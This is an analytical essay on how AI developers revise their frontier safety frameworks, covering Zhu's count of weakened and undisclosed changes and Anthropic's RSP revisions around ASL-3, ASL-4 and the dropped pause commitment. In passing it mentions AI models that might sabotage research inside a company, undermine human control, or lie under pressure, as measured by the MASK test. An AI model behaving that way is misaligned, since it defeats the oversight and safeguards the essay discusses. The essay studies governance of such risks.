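Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, reach a similar conclusion about people saving for old age. A saver will learn later how urgently she needs money, which nobody else can check, and she expects to be tempted to spend too much. She should leave all her choices open if there is no temptation, and decide everything in advance if she has nothing to learn. When she faces both, the best plan includes a minimum level of saving. Under a wide range of assumptions about how her needs vary, that minimum is the whole plan, and she is free to save more. The minimum should be higher when the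 temptation is stronger.

This works because no genuine need could explain a strong enough wish to spend more, so giving the saver a choice at that point only lets her give in to temptation. If an outsider could verify her needs, there would be no trade-off, because a contract could release the money exactly when she needed it. Amador and colleagues show that the same mathematics applies when people ignore how their choices affect others, which is closer to an AI developer's situation.

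In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov later corrected two of the results and showed that the best plan can also involve "money burning", a penalty that hurts the saver and benefits nobody. Such a penalty can work in the example above, where the developer gains 5 by dropping a sound safeguard and 9.5 by dropping a flawed one. If dropping any safeguard carried a penalty of 6, perhaps through a compulsory delay, the developer would drop only flawed ones. After subtracting the penalty, society would gain 5.2, slightly more than with the reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time. The penalty would have to be carefully chosen, though. If the developer bore only 1 percent of the harm, it would gain 9.8 from dropping a sound safeguard and 9.98 from dropping a flawed one, so only a penalty between those two values would stop it from dropping sound safeguards while still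 letting it drop flawed ones.

*Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes how world trade rules let a government set any tariff below an agreed cap. To exceed the cap, the government must investigate and show that imports have seriously injured a domestic industry or are likely to. Between 1995 and 2010, governments opened emergency cases covering 1,618 product categories and imposed the extra protection in 681 of them. The investigations therefore seem to stop many requests, although governments may have abandoned some for other reasons.

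In Beshkar and Bond's model, the more a country's tariffs hurt other countries, the more the agreement should rely on verification rather than the government's discretion. The harm from an AI catastrophe would fall mostly on people outside the company, so by this reasoning a developer should have very little discretion to loosen its safeguards. Cheaper verification also lets countries agree to lower tariff caps. Similarly, a developer could more easily promise a strict safeguard if there were a quick and reliable way to check whether it still works.

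### Captured reviewers, modest promises and unbound rivals

The worked example takes the reviewer's accuracy as given, but in practice a developer may choose the reviewer, pay for the review and supply most of the evidence. A fully captured reviewer approves everything, which brings the gain back to zero. This could be worse than having no reviewer, because outsiders might trust the approval. An overly cautious reviewer does less damage, because even if it blocks every request, society still gets the 4.6 from the fixed rule.

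A developer can also make an honest reviewer less effective by resubmitting rejected requests. Suppose the reviewer is right 80 percent of the time and judges each submission independently. If the developer can submit each request twice, the chance of blocking an unjustified one falls from 80 to 64 percent. The expected gain falls from 5.12 to about 4.4, so the fixed rule is better again. A reviewer therefore has to be able to reject a request permanently, or at least until there is new evidence.

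Few developers have reviewers who could do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. OpenAI had one of the highest scores for having someone challenge management, but it was only 50 percent, partly because the company's leaders can make decisions without its Safety Advisory Group. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that under voluntary commitments, developers define safety, judge their own performance, and don't have to justify their decisions to anyone who can impose consequences. If so, review at most companies today is closer to free revision than to the 80 percent case.

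The example also assumes that the developer has already promised the safeguard, but a developer that expects to be held to its promises may promise less. After counting the harm it avoids, the developer's expected loss is 6.35 under the fixed rule and 3.37 with the reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time. If the developer valued the reputational benefit of a credible framework at 5, it would reject the fixed rule and accept the reviewed one. Society would then get 5.12 from the reviewed rule and nothing from the fixed one.

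Governments often leave themselves this kind of room in trade agreements. Beshkar and Bond report that in 2007, the agreed cap was higher than the tariff charged in 54 percent of the sectors they examined, and another 22 percent had no cap. A government can raise its tariffs in those sectors without breaking or renegotiating the agreement. They also cite evidence that countries with antidumping laws, which probably make exceptions easier to use, agree to lower caps.

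Vague wording can give a developer room within a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. All twelve developers scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept. Koremenos argues similarly that the United States may ratify a permanent treaty precisely because it is too vague to require much. A framework that hasn't changed for years may therefore be a firm commitment or hardly a commitment at all, depending on what it requires.

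Competitors complicate the example. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model without the safeguard, and most would-be attackers switch to it. The safeguard used to avert harm worth 20. It now averts only 6, while its drawbacks still amount to 10, so the same arithmetic as before justifies dropping it, even though nothing is wrong with its design. Anthropic has made a related argument against binding itself when its rivals do not.

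But suppose there are two developers, and attackers can use whichever model is unprotected. The safeguard averts harm worth 40, at a total cost of 20, if both developers adopt it, but averts nothing if only one does. Each developer can truthfully say that its own safeguard is useless while the other has none, and if both act on this, society forgoes a net gain of 20. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

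Even a perfectly accurate reviewer would not prevent this if it considered one company at a time, because each request would be justified on its own facts and the reviewer would approve both. To keep both safeguards, the companies would need an agreement with each other or a regulator with authority over both.

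## Do revisions mostly strengthen or weaken commitments, and are the changes disclosed?

When AI developers change an existing commitment in a safety framework, they usually weaken it, and they usually leave readers to work out exactly what changed. The main evidence is Zhu's finding that 75 percent of material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. For 64 percent of all material changes, readers could not have fully identified the change from the developers' explanations alone. But a weaker commitment isn't always a worse one, and both figures depend on how Zhu counted.

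### How Zhu counted the changes

Zhu collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with each developer's account of its revisions, such as a changelog or an announcement. Five developers have published only one version, so the findings concern the other seven: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean company Naver. These seven have issued 19 revisions, and Zhu compared the old and new texts for 12 of them. Of the seven revisions Zhu did not compare, five were Anthropic's and came with a redline, a copy of the new version that marks every edit, so readers could already see the changes.

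The comparison covers 710 commitments, which range from practices the developer "must" follow to ones it "may" follow. Zhu looked for each old commitment in the new version, recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it, and listed the new commitments. A relocated commitment now appears only in a separate document or among non-binding recommendations.

A change is material if it affects what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how firm it is, what the developer discloses, or what must happen after a given test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without strengthening or weakening it is not.

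Zhu then classified each material change by what a reader would learn from the developer's account alone. A change was *announced* if the reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was *partially announced* if the developer mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without giving the direction. For example, Microsoft wrote that it was adjusting how often it updates its framework, but not that reviews would become less frequent. A change was *silent* if the account gave no sign of it. Zhu uses "silent" to describe what outsiders can see, without implying anything about motive.

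If *M* is the number of material changes in a revision, *P* the number partially announced and *S* the number silent, then

strict silent revision rate = (*P* + *S*) / *M*

lenient silent revision rate = *S* / *M*

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its safety framework weakened or removed 30 of the earlier version's 41 commitments, strengthened two and left nine materially unchanged. It also added ten commitments, for a total of 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18 of these changes in its changelog, including the competitor clause, and partially announced another 14.

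The remaining ten changes were not disclosed. One affected a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access", which remains only as a clause on outside evaluation that OpenAI can use at its discretion. The strict rate is (14 + 10) / 42, or 57 percent, and the lenient rate is 10 / 42, or 24 percent.

The strict test is easier to pass than it sounds, because one announcement can cover many changes. In February 2026, Anthropic removed a promise to delete a model's weights in certain circumstances. Its announcement didn't mention deletion, but Zhu counted the change as announced because Anthropic said it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments".

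### Which way the changes went

Developers materially changed more than half of their existing commitments. Of 306 such changes, 230 (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, according to Zhu. Leaving out any one developer keeps that share between 67 and 78 percent. It drops the most without Anthropic, because 103 of Anthropic's 117 changes to existing commitments were of these three kinds.

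Three of the twelve revisions strengthened more commitments than they weakened. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision strengthened 10 commitments and weakened 6, and Meta's revision the same month strengthened 13 and weakened 11. A small xAI revision in December 2025 strengthened 3 and weakened 1.

### How much developers disclosed

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of what had changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which developers announced 140, partially announced 134 and did not announce 118. Zhu's headline rate of unannounced changes is therefore 64 percent if partial announcements are counted as unannounced, and 30 percent if they are not.

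These rates leave out xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Counting all 88 of its material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 percent and the lenient rate to 43 percent.

The rates also depend on what is counted. A developer that splits one promise into three and covers all three with a single vague line is credited with three partial announcements instead of one. When Zhu counted sections of the frameworks instead of single commitments, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

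Longer accounts don't seem to make revisions much clearer. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its policy, and readers still could not fully identify 58 of its 86 material changes. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 of its framework ran to 358 words, including a six-item changelog, and left 13 of 27 changes unclear. Revisions whose accounts contained more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, but with only eight revisions this could easily be chance. Dividing the number of items by the number of changes almost eliminates the relationship.

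A redline discloses changes better. Zhu checked one of Anthropic's redlined revisions and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. Without it, two of the five would have counted as undisclosed on the strict reading. But a redline doesn't show which edits matter, and Anthropic never said whether two of the five changes strengthened or weakened its commitments.

Developers sometimes replace a framework without giving it a new version number, and the rates above don't cover these replacements. Zhu found nine such cases. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected spelling, but in early 2025 Meta narrowed the scope of its whole framework this way, from models that matched or exceeded the abilities of the most advanced models to only those that exceeded them.

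California's SB 53 doesn't appear to have improved disclosure so far. The strict rate was 60 percent across the three revisions before the law took effect in January 2026 and 67 percent across the five after it. But the two groups contain different companies. Of the two developers in both, Anthropic's rate rose from 56 to 67 percent and Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 percent. Across all twelve revisions, the share of changes that weakened a commitment fell slightly, from 78 percent before the law to 72 percent after it. There are too few cases to detect a small effect of the law in either direction.

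### Do developers disclose weakenings less often?

On the strict reading, developers did not disclose 70 percent of weakenings (counting removals and relocations as weakenings) and 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, they did not disclose 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings. Developers therefore mentioned weakenings almost as often as strengthenings, but described them more vaguely.

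Much of this gap comes from one company. Google DeepMind weakened 23 commitments over two revisions and fully announced none of those changes, but fully announced 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without Google DeepMind, the strict figures are 65 percent for weakenings and 59 percent for strengthenings. Zhu points out that weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions, which is some evidence of a wider pattern. But four of the eight revisions contained four strengthenings or fewer, so a single change could reverse the result for one of them.

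Zhu considers two explanations for incomplete changelogs. The first is that the people who write them may describe the changes they intended and overlook smaller ones that came with them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan similarly explained the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* by arguing that NASA's work was so specialised that nobody saw how its small deviations from the rules added up. Such oversights would explain why changelogs are incomplete, but not why they would treat weakenings and strengthenings differently. The second explanation is that organisations publicise changes that make them look good and say less about the rest.

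Concealment fits Google DeepMind's record better than the other companies'. Developers have good reason to publicise new safeguards, yet they failed to fully announce 62 percent of the commitments they added. For most developers, brevity or carelessness therefore probably explains more of the omissions than concealment does.

### What Google DeepMind and xAI changed

The table shows four changes from Zhu's study, the last of which is a strengthening.

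| Commitment | Earlier version | Later version | What the developer published about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's threshold for speeding up AI research, September 2025 | The model "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | The model "has been used" to accelerate it substantially from "historical rates" | That it had "sharpened" its definitions |
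| xAI's limit on dishonesty, June 2026 | A dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK | Risks must be "acceptable", with a margin of security | Nothing |
| Naver's testing schedule, July 2026 | Every three months, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance | An assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards | That it had replaced the performance criterion |
| Google DeepMind's security for models that could be dangerously misused, April 2026 | Security level 2 | Security level 2+, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states | An entry in its changelog |

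In the first row, the loss of "can" may matter more than the loss of "2x", which was only an example, and the speed of AI progress is hard to measure anyway. Under version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model could reach the threshold by being able to speed up research enough. Under version 3.0, a model reaches it only after someone has used the model to speed up research that much. By then the company may have been running the model for months without the safeguards that the threshold requires, although its early-warning tests might catch the problem sooner.

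The new baseline is also looser, because "historical rates" could come to include later and faster years, whereas the rate of progress from 2020 to 2024 is fixed. If progress speeds up a little every year, the company might never find a substantial acceleration.

The company's announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), disclosed little of this. It presented the sharper definitions as a way to focus the strictest measures on the most serious threats. It also described two changes that did strengthen the framework: a new threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and safety reviews for some models that the company uses only internally.

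Stelling and colleagues found that the same revision, which Google DeepMind published while they were grading its framework, weakened the framework in several other ways. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind promised that its safety case, the argument that a model's risks are acceptable, "will be updated" through further testing. In version 3.0, it "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind also merged two thresholds for cyberattacks into one and dropped the numbers attached to them.

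The company's next revision, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), was better. It introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that they might undermine human control. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, called the update "a meaningful improvement" but pointed out that the company hadn't explained how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice.

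Google DeepMind did not restore either "can" or "2x". It also changed its revision clause without mentioning it in the changelog. Version 3.0 promised that the framework would be "updated at least once a year", while version 3.1 promises only that it will be "reviewed" that often. This may just be a correction, since version 3.0 also said that the company "may" make changes after its yearly assessment. But under the old wording, a year without a new version would have looked like a missed commitment.

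Stelling and colleagues also compared xAI's draft of February 2025 with its version of August 2025. In the draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards by attacking them. In the August version, xAI said only that it "may" give vetted outside teams unredacted copies of its publications. It also changed a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, saying instead that it "may" do so.

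In December 2025, xAI (2025) still required a model to meet two numerical limits for release. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, which compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. In the June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) replaced these limits with a general judgement about whether each risk is acceptable.

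The new rule is broader, applying to every serious risk xAI identifies and covering further development as well as release. These risks include manipulation, which the company had not previously treated as a separate risk. But outsiders cannot check xAI's judgement about what is acceptable in the way they could have checked a model's MASK score against the old limit.

### Does a weaker commitment mean a developer used a loophole?

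Some changes that Zhu counts as weakenings also strengthened the commitment in another respect. For example, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework required a safety review before "large scale" internal deployments of certain models, while version 3.1 requires one before "high-risk" internal deployments. A small team using a model to automate AI research would now need a review, but a large rollout for routine office work might not.

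Zhu counts mixed changes, which both strengthen and weaken commitments, as weakenings. Excluding the 54 mixed changes lowers the share of weakenings from 75 to 70 percent. Even if all of them counted as strengthenings, the share would still be about 58 percent.

The coding is another source of doubt. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the first round, and the reliability checks used further runs of Claude and other versions of it. No human apart from Zhu coded the changes independently. Using a model made by one of the companies in the study is awkward, and the results don't settle whether it favoured Anthropic. Anthropic did worse than average on direction, with 88 percent of its changes to existing commitments counted as weakenings, but better than average on disclosure, with a strict rate of 62 percent and a lenient rate of 24 percent.

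In a sample of 50 commitments, ratings from two other Claude models closely matched Zhu's on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker. Agreement was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on whether the developer had announced the change was only about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were over whether a change had been announced or only partially announced.

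The lenient rate is especially uncertain. It fell from 53 to 30 percent when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, mainly because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partial announcements. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. The finding that most changes weakened commitments is therefore more secure than any exact figure for how many changes were silent.

Zhu also had no comparison group. Companies may be just as vague when they revise their privacy policies or supplier rules, in which case the problem would have little to do with AI.

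The high share of weakenings is harder to interpret than the lack of disclosure. Developers weakened existing commitments three times as often as they strengthened them. If their first frameworks had been too strict about as often as too lenient, honest corrections would have gone in both directions about equally. So either the first versions tended to be too strict, or the developers' interests influenced the corrections, or both. A count of changes can't show which.

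Some of the lost commitments were probably not worth much. A model could have lied in 49 percent of cases and still met xAI's limit on dishonesty. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* complained that MASK, the test used for that limit, had "almost nothing to do with" the risk of a catastrophe caused by a model with harmful goals of its own. If that is right, dropping the limit did little harm. The limit on biology and chemistry questions was more valuable because it directly tested whether xAI's safeguards worked against a recognised danger.

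Stelling and colleagues accept that some of the changes they found may reflect what developers had learned. A developer might also simplify its public document while making its internal practice stricter. They argue that without a changelog and reasons for each change, outsiders can't easily tell such cases from a real loss of protection.

Additions are the best evidence that developers use revision to adapt. Developers added 173 commitments across the twelve revisions, and the 75 percent figure excludes them. When a developer recognises a new danger, it often writes a new commitment instead of strengthening an old one, as Google DeepMind and xAI both did for manipulation. xAI also added a promise to carry out a full risk assessment of its models at least once a year. If additions are counted alongside strengthenings, weakenings make up only 48 percent of all material changes.

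But a third of the additions came from Meta's 2026 revision, and without Meta the share of weakenings rises to 55 percent. Zhu also counts every commitment equally, whether the developer promises to do something or only says it may. And additions don't necessarily make up for what a developer removes. For example, a new threshold for manipulation doesn't replace an outside test of whether a model's safeguards against biological weapons work.

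To tell whether a developer weakened a commitment in order to escape it, one would also need to know how close its models were to triggering it at the time. Zhu didn't record this. Stelling and colleagues consider unexplained changes more worrying when they come shortly before an important release.

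## Were Anthropic's commitments loosened just before they would bind?

Anthropic has published enough about its policy and its models for outsiders to check the timing of three revisions. By the end of March 2025 it had dropped a promise to define its ASL-4 safety level by the time it reached ASL-3. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. In February 2026 it gave up its commitment to pause on its own if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Eight and a half months later, Anthropic concluded that it had reached a threshold much like one that could have forced it to pause under the old rules.

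Each time, the board approved the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic didn't have to give the public any time to react. Anthropic didn't mention the trust's advice in any of the changelog entries.

### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3, and so on". This meant that before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to specify the abilities that would call for ASL-4 and the "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was getting close to those abilities.

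Until October 2024, a safety level described both a model and its safeguards. Version 2.0 changed it to describe only the safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined when a model needed them. A model could now need ASL-3 safeguards because of its knowledge of biology, even if its other abilities required no new safeguards. It therefore made less sense to talk about defining the next level of model.

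Anthropic recorded that it had dropped the promise only in its changelog entry for version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, and keeping the promise would have added "unnecessary complexity". It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On its website, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and announced the new promise without mentioning the one it replaced.

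Claude Opus 4 came out seven weeks later. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company's modelling suggested Opus 4 might help someone make a virus like the one that causes COVID. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 protections, so it applied them as a precaution.

The same day, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the online publication Obsolete, accused the company of breaking its 2023 promise. The article reports that a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added, correctly, that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Version 2.1 had added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme and had split the threshold for AI research into two levels. But the policy still lacked the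 detailed warning sign evaluations. Obsolete corrected its article to acknowledge that a document linked from Anthropic's website did discuss the change.

The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its policy at any time, saying it had "a defined process" for updates. That process determines who must approve a change, but they can still approve one just before a commitment applies. Obsolete questioned the independence of the process. TIME had reported in 2024 that the trust would appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by that November, yet in May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors.

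There is a good case that Anthropic was learning. It had a sensible reason for restructuring its policy seven months before the release, and version 2.1 supplied the thresholds that the 2023 promise required. But the part it dropped was also the hardest, and Anthropic had expected since 2023 that a reliable ASL-4 test would be difficult to build. Its argument about levels doesn't explain why it couldn't have promised to publish warning tests for each higher threshold instead.

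The missing tests mattered when Anthropic announced that it had "ruled out that Claude Opus 4 needs the ASL-4 Standard". Under the 2023 promise, Anthropic would have chosen the tests before it had a model to judge. Without those tests, readers had to trust a method that Anthropic could have chosen after seeing how the model performed.

It is unclear when Anthropic stopped considering itself bound. If it was in October 2024, as the spokesperson suggested, the company dropped the promise well before it came due. If it was in March 2025, Opus 4 was probably already in training, and the promise may have been overdue. Outsiders also don't know whether Anthropic had unpublished tests that would have met the old requirement.

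Anthropic had already changed some rules after failing to follow them. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four lapses. It had finished a round of tests late, replaced the tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and, in one domain, not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer. In response, it relaxed two of the rules, doubling the interval between tests and replacing the sixfold figure with a general requirement.

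Anthropic was probably right to replace the sixfold figure because, as it said, the science wasn't mature enough to support a precise number. The company also disclosed its lapses voluntarily and concluded that it needed better compliance tracking as well as a more flexible policy. But a developer that relaxes each rule it fails to meet will always appear compliant, so outsiders can learn little from a clean record under such a policy.

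### The security change before Claude Opus 4

The ASL-3 security standard is supposed to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights. Before May 2025, the only insiders it expressly excluded from that group were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. An employee counted as sophisticated if they had access to systems that process model weights.

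The old text was about to apply, if it didn't already. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model needed it. Eight days after the change, Anthropic announced that it had reached this point with Opus 4.

Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers that ASL-3 security was meant to address. It said the biological danger depended on large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which a jailbreak that anyone could copy was more likely to cause than a theft. It added that few employees could steal the model. It said the danger from automated AI research came mostly from a model sabotaging work inside the company, which would not require a theft.

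Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed both arguments. He pointed out that someone might steal a model for its commercial value, and it could then spread widely and reach people who wanted to build weapons. A model able to do a junior researcher's job would also help a careless or hostile rival speed up its own AI research. ASL-3 security also had to be good enough for every model up to the ASL-4 threshold, including ones much more capable than Opus 4.

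Greenblatt also thought the exclusion might cover a large share of Anthropic's technical staff, because the company hadn't explained which systems counted. An exclusion that broad would also weaken the standard against outsiders, since criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. And employees could no longer test their company's security simply by asking themselves whether they could steal the weights.

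Greenblatt's most serious concern was that Anthropic might have been violating its own policy. If its security met the new standard but not the old one, it would have been out of compliance from when it could no longer rule out ASL-3 until it changed the policy. He acknowledged innocent explanations. For example, Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep.

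Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, later gave an account that supports part of each side's case. Staff had disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard required. Some believed it covered technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky thought was unrealistic in the time available. Others believed it excluded sophisticated insiders, and he thought Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without one of its main new protections, a limit on how quickly data can leave its systems. The wording did need clarifying, but just before the standard became binding, Anthropic chose the reading it could meet.

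Of the three revisions, this one looks most like a way out of a commitment. Anthropic cited no new test result, attack or incident. It could have made the same arguments in October 2024, when it last clarified which attackers the ASL-3 standard covered. In the changelog, Anthropic explained the new exclusion but not why it had to come that week.

Anthropic did disclose the change well. It published a redline and explained its reasons, although it called the revision "minor". The stakes may also have been modest, because a new exclusion for insiders matters less than releasing a model with no protection against theft. Greenblatt himself did not think somewhat weaker security for Opus 4 was a very big deal, and he believed rivals with similarly capable models had much worse protections.

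The company's internal records could settle most of this. The timing was a coincidence if Anthropic's staff proposed the exclusion in January because the threat analysis didn't justify the expense. But if they proposed it in May, after a security review found that the company would fail, Anthropic changed the standard to pass. The published text can't settle the question because it would be the same in both cases.

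### What version 3.0 replaced

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic's policy allowed exceptions from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, traces its escape clause back to 2023, when it covered only an extreme emergency. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, while acknowledging the danger and urging the US government to act. Although the change appeared in a footnote,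 it made every safeguard in the policy conditional in principle.

Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Under version 3.0, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. Version 3.0 also turned protection against theft by the most capable states, which ASL-4 would have required, into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the protections it already had in place.

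In exchange, Anthropic introduced its roadmap and its Risk Reports, which also cover some models it uses only internally. It promised outside review of some reports, but this is required only if a report covers "highly capable" models and Anthropic has removed information that matters to the assessment. Williams and Freund think the reports and the roadmap are valuable, but warn that Anthropic still sets its own goals and is "grading its own homework".

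### Was Anthropic about to have to pause?

In February 2026, Anthropic probably did not loosen its commitments just before they would bind. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, it said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached AI R&D-4, the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research. A model reaches that threshold if it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

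Reaching AI R&D-4 would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model with goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them. It would not by itself have stopped the company. Anthropic had already written a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered much of what the affirmative case required, and published it on the day of that announcement.

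The demanding requirements came with the higher thresholds, for AI that could dramatically speed up AI progress or substantially help a state develop weapons. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching these within two years, according to Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0. He didn't believe the company could secure its models against states in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause.

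Anthropic therefore removed the pause commitment when the company could see that keeping it might soon become very burdensome, but before the commitment required a pause. Karnofsky was open about this. He thought waiting until the last moment would send a worse signal to other companies, and that the last moment might be near.

But version 3.0 also removed AI R&D-4, the threshold that Anthropic was finding hard to rule out, and the duty to write an affirmative case. Only the higher research threshold remained. The timing is more suspicious here, although the report Anthropic had just published suggests that the duty would not have been hard to meet. Anthropic mainly avoided having to declare that its explanation was good enough.

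### The argument over version 3.0

Karnofsky's defence rests largely on what Anthropic had learned from its own policy. He had expected that companies could identify a fairly clear point at which a model became dangerous. Yet nine months after the release of Opus 4, despite a large randomised trial, Anthropic had neither a good argument that the biological risk was low nor convincing evidence that it was high. If the higher thresholds turned out to be this unclear, Anthropic might have to pause when it couldn't persuade anyone else that there was a danger.

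He also argued that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could force a pause, so the company was under enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure. This is a serious argument against strict commitments, because a developer that can't change a rule can still avoid it by deciding that its condition hasn't been met.

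Karnofsky thinks public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He credits the ASL-3 commitment with getting many teams to cooperate on jailbreak protections that Anthropic would not otherwise have built. ASL-4 security, by contrast, seemed so far out of reach that people had little reason to work on it urgently.

His own example can also support the other side, because Anthropic built those protections while its policy still barred it from deploying a dangerous model without them. The roadmap relies mainly on embarrassment, which is easier to endure than a delayed launch. Karnofsky accepted that the roadmap might be a weaker incentive, though he was fairly optimistic.

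The early results are encouraging. According to its archive of past goals, Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could match its bug bounty participants, but it met that goal early, judging by a comparison with the bounty programmes it ran from April to September 2026. But this research project also benefited the company's products, so it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a goal required it to turn away revenue.

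Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They reasoned that Anthropic had three options when it doubted it could keep the pause commitment. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the commitment and later invoke the escape clause, which would tempt it to exaggerate how little risk it was adding. Or it could openly drop the commitment and offer something else, which they thought was best.

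They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, while a report in which a company admits to high risk and justifies going ahead would attract much less attention. Karnofsky thought that in the political climate of early 2026, a lone pause would instead make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff.

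Anthropic could have put more in place of the old commitment. Williams and Freund suggest it could have guaranteed a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain level of ability. Anthropic could have kept these promises whatever its competitors did, so its argument about falling behind them doesn't explain why it left the promises out.

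The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic should be honest about what it would no longer do, but he argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi, April 2026) that it had broken promises other people had relied on. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company's hands.

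Habryka called Anthropic's old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought the company was right to abandon it. Neither he nor Mowshowitz thought Anthropic should pause merely because it had once said it would. They objected that the promise had helped Anthropic for years before it imposed any burden. It reassured people who were deciding whether to work for the company or support it, and some might have decided differently if they had known that Anthropic would drop the promise once it looked burdensome. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, but he accepted that the company was responsible for the stronger impression many people had.

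The timing and the openness count in Anthropic's favour. It acted months ahead of any pause, announced the main change, and had been debating it internally for about a year. But Zhu found that readers still could not fully identify two-thirds of the individual changes. Some of the reasons were also not new. Competitors were an obvious problem in 2023, and even Karnofsky did not consider the poor prospects for regulation a recent discovery. Anthropic had mostly learned that keeping its commitment would require more sacrifice than it was willing to make alone. That is real information, but a company that had never intended to keep such a promise would have learned the same thing.

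### A moving threshold for automated research

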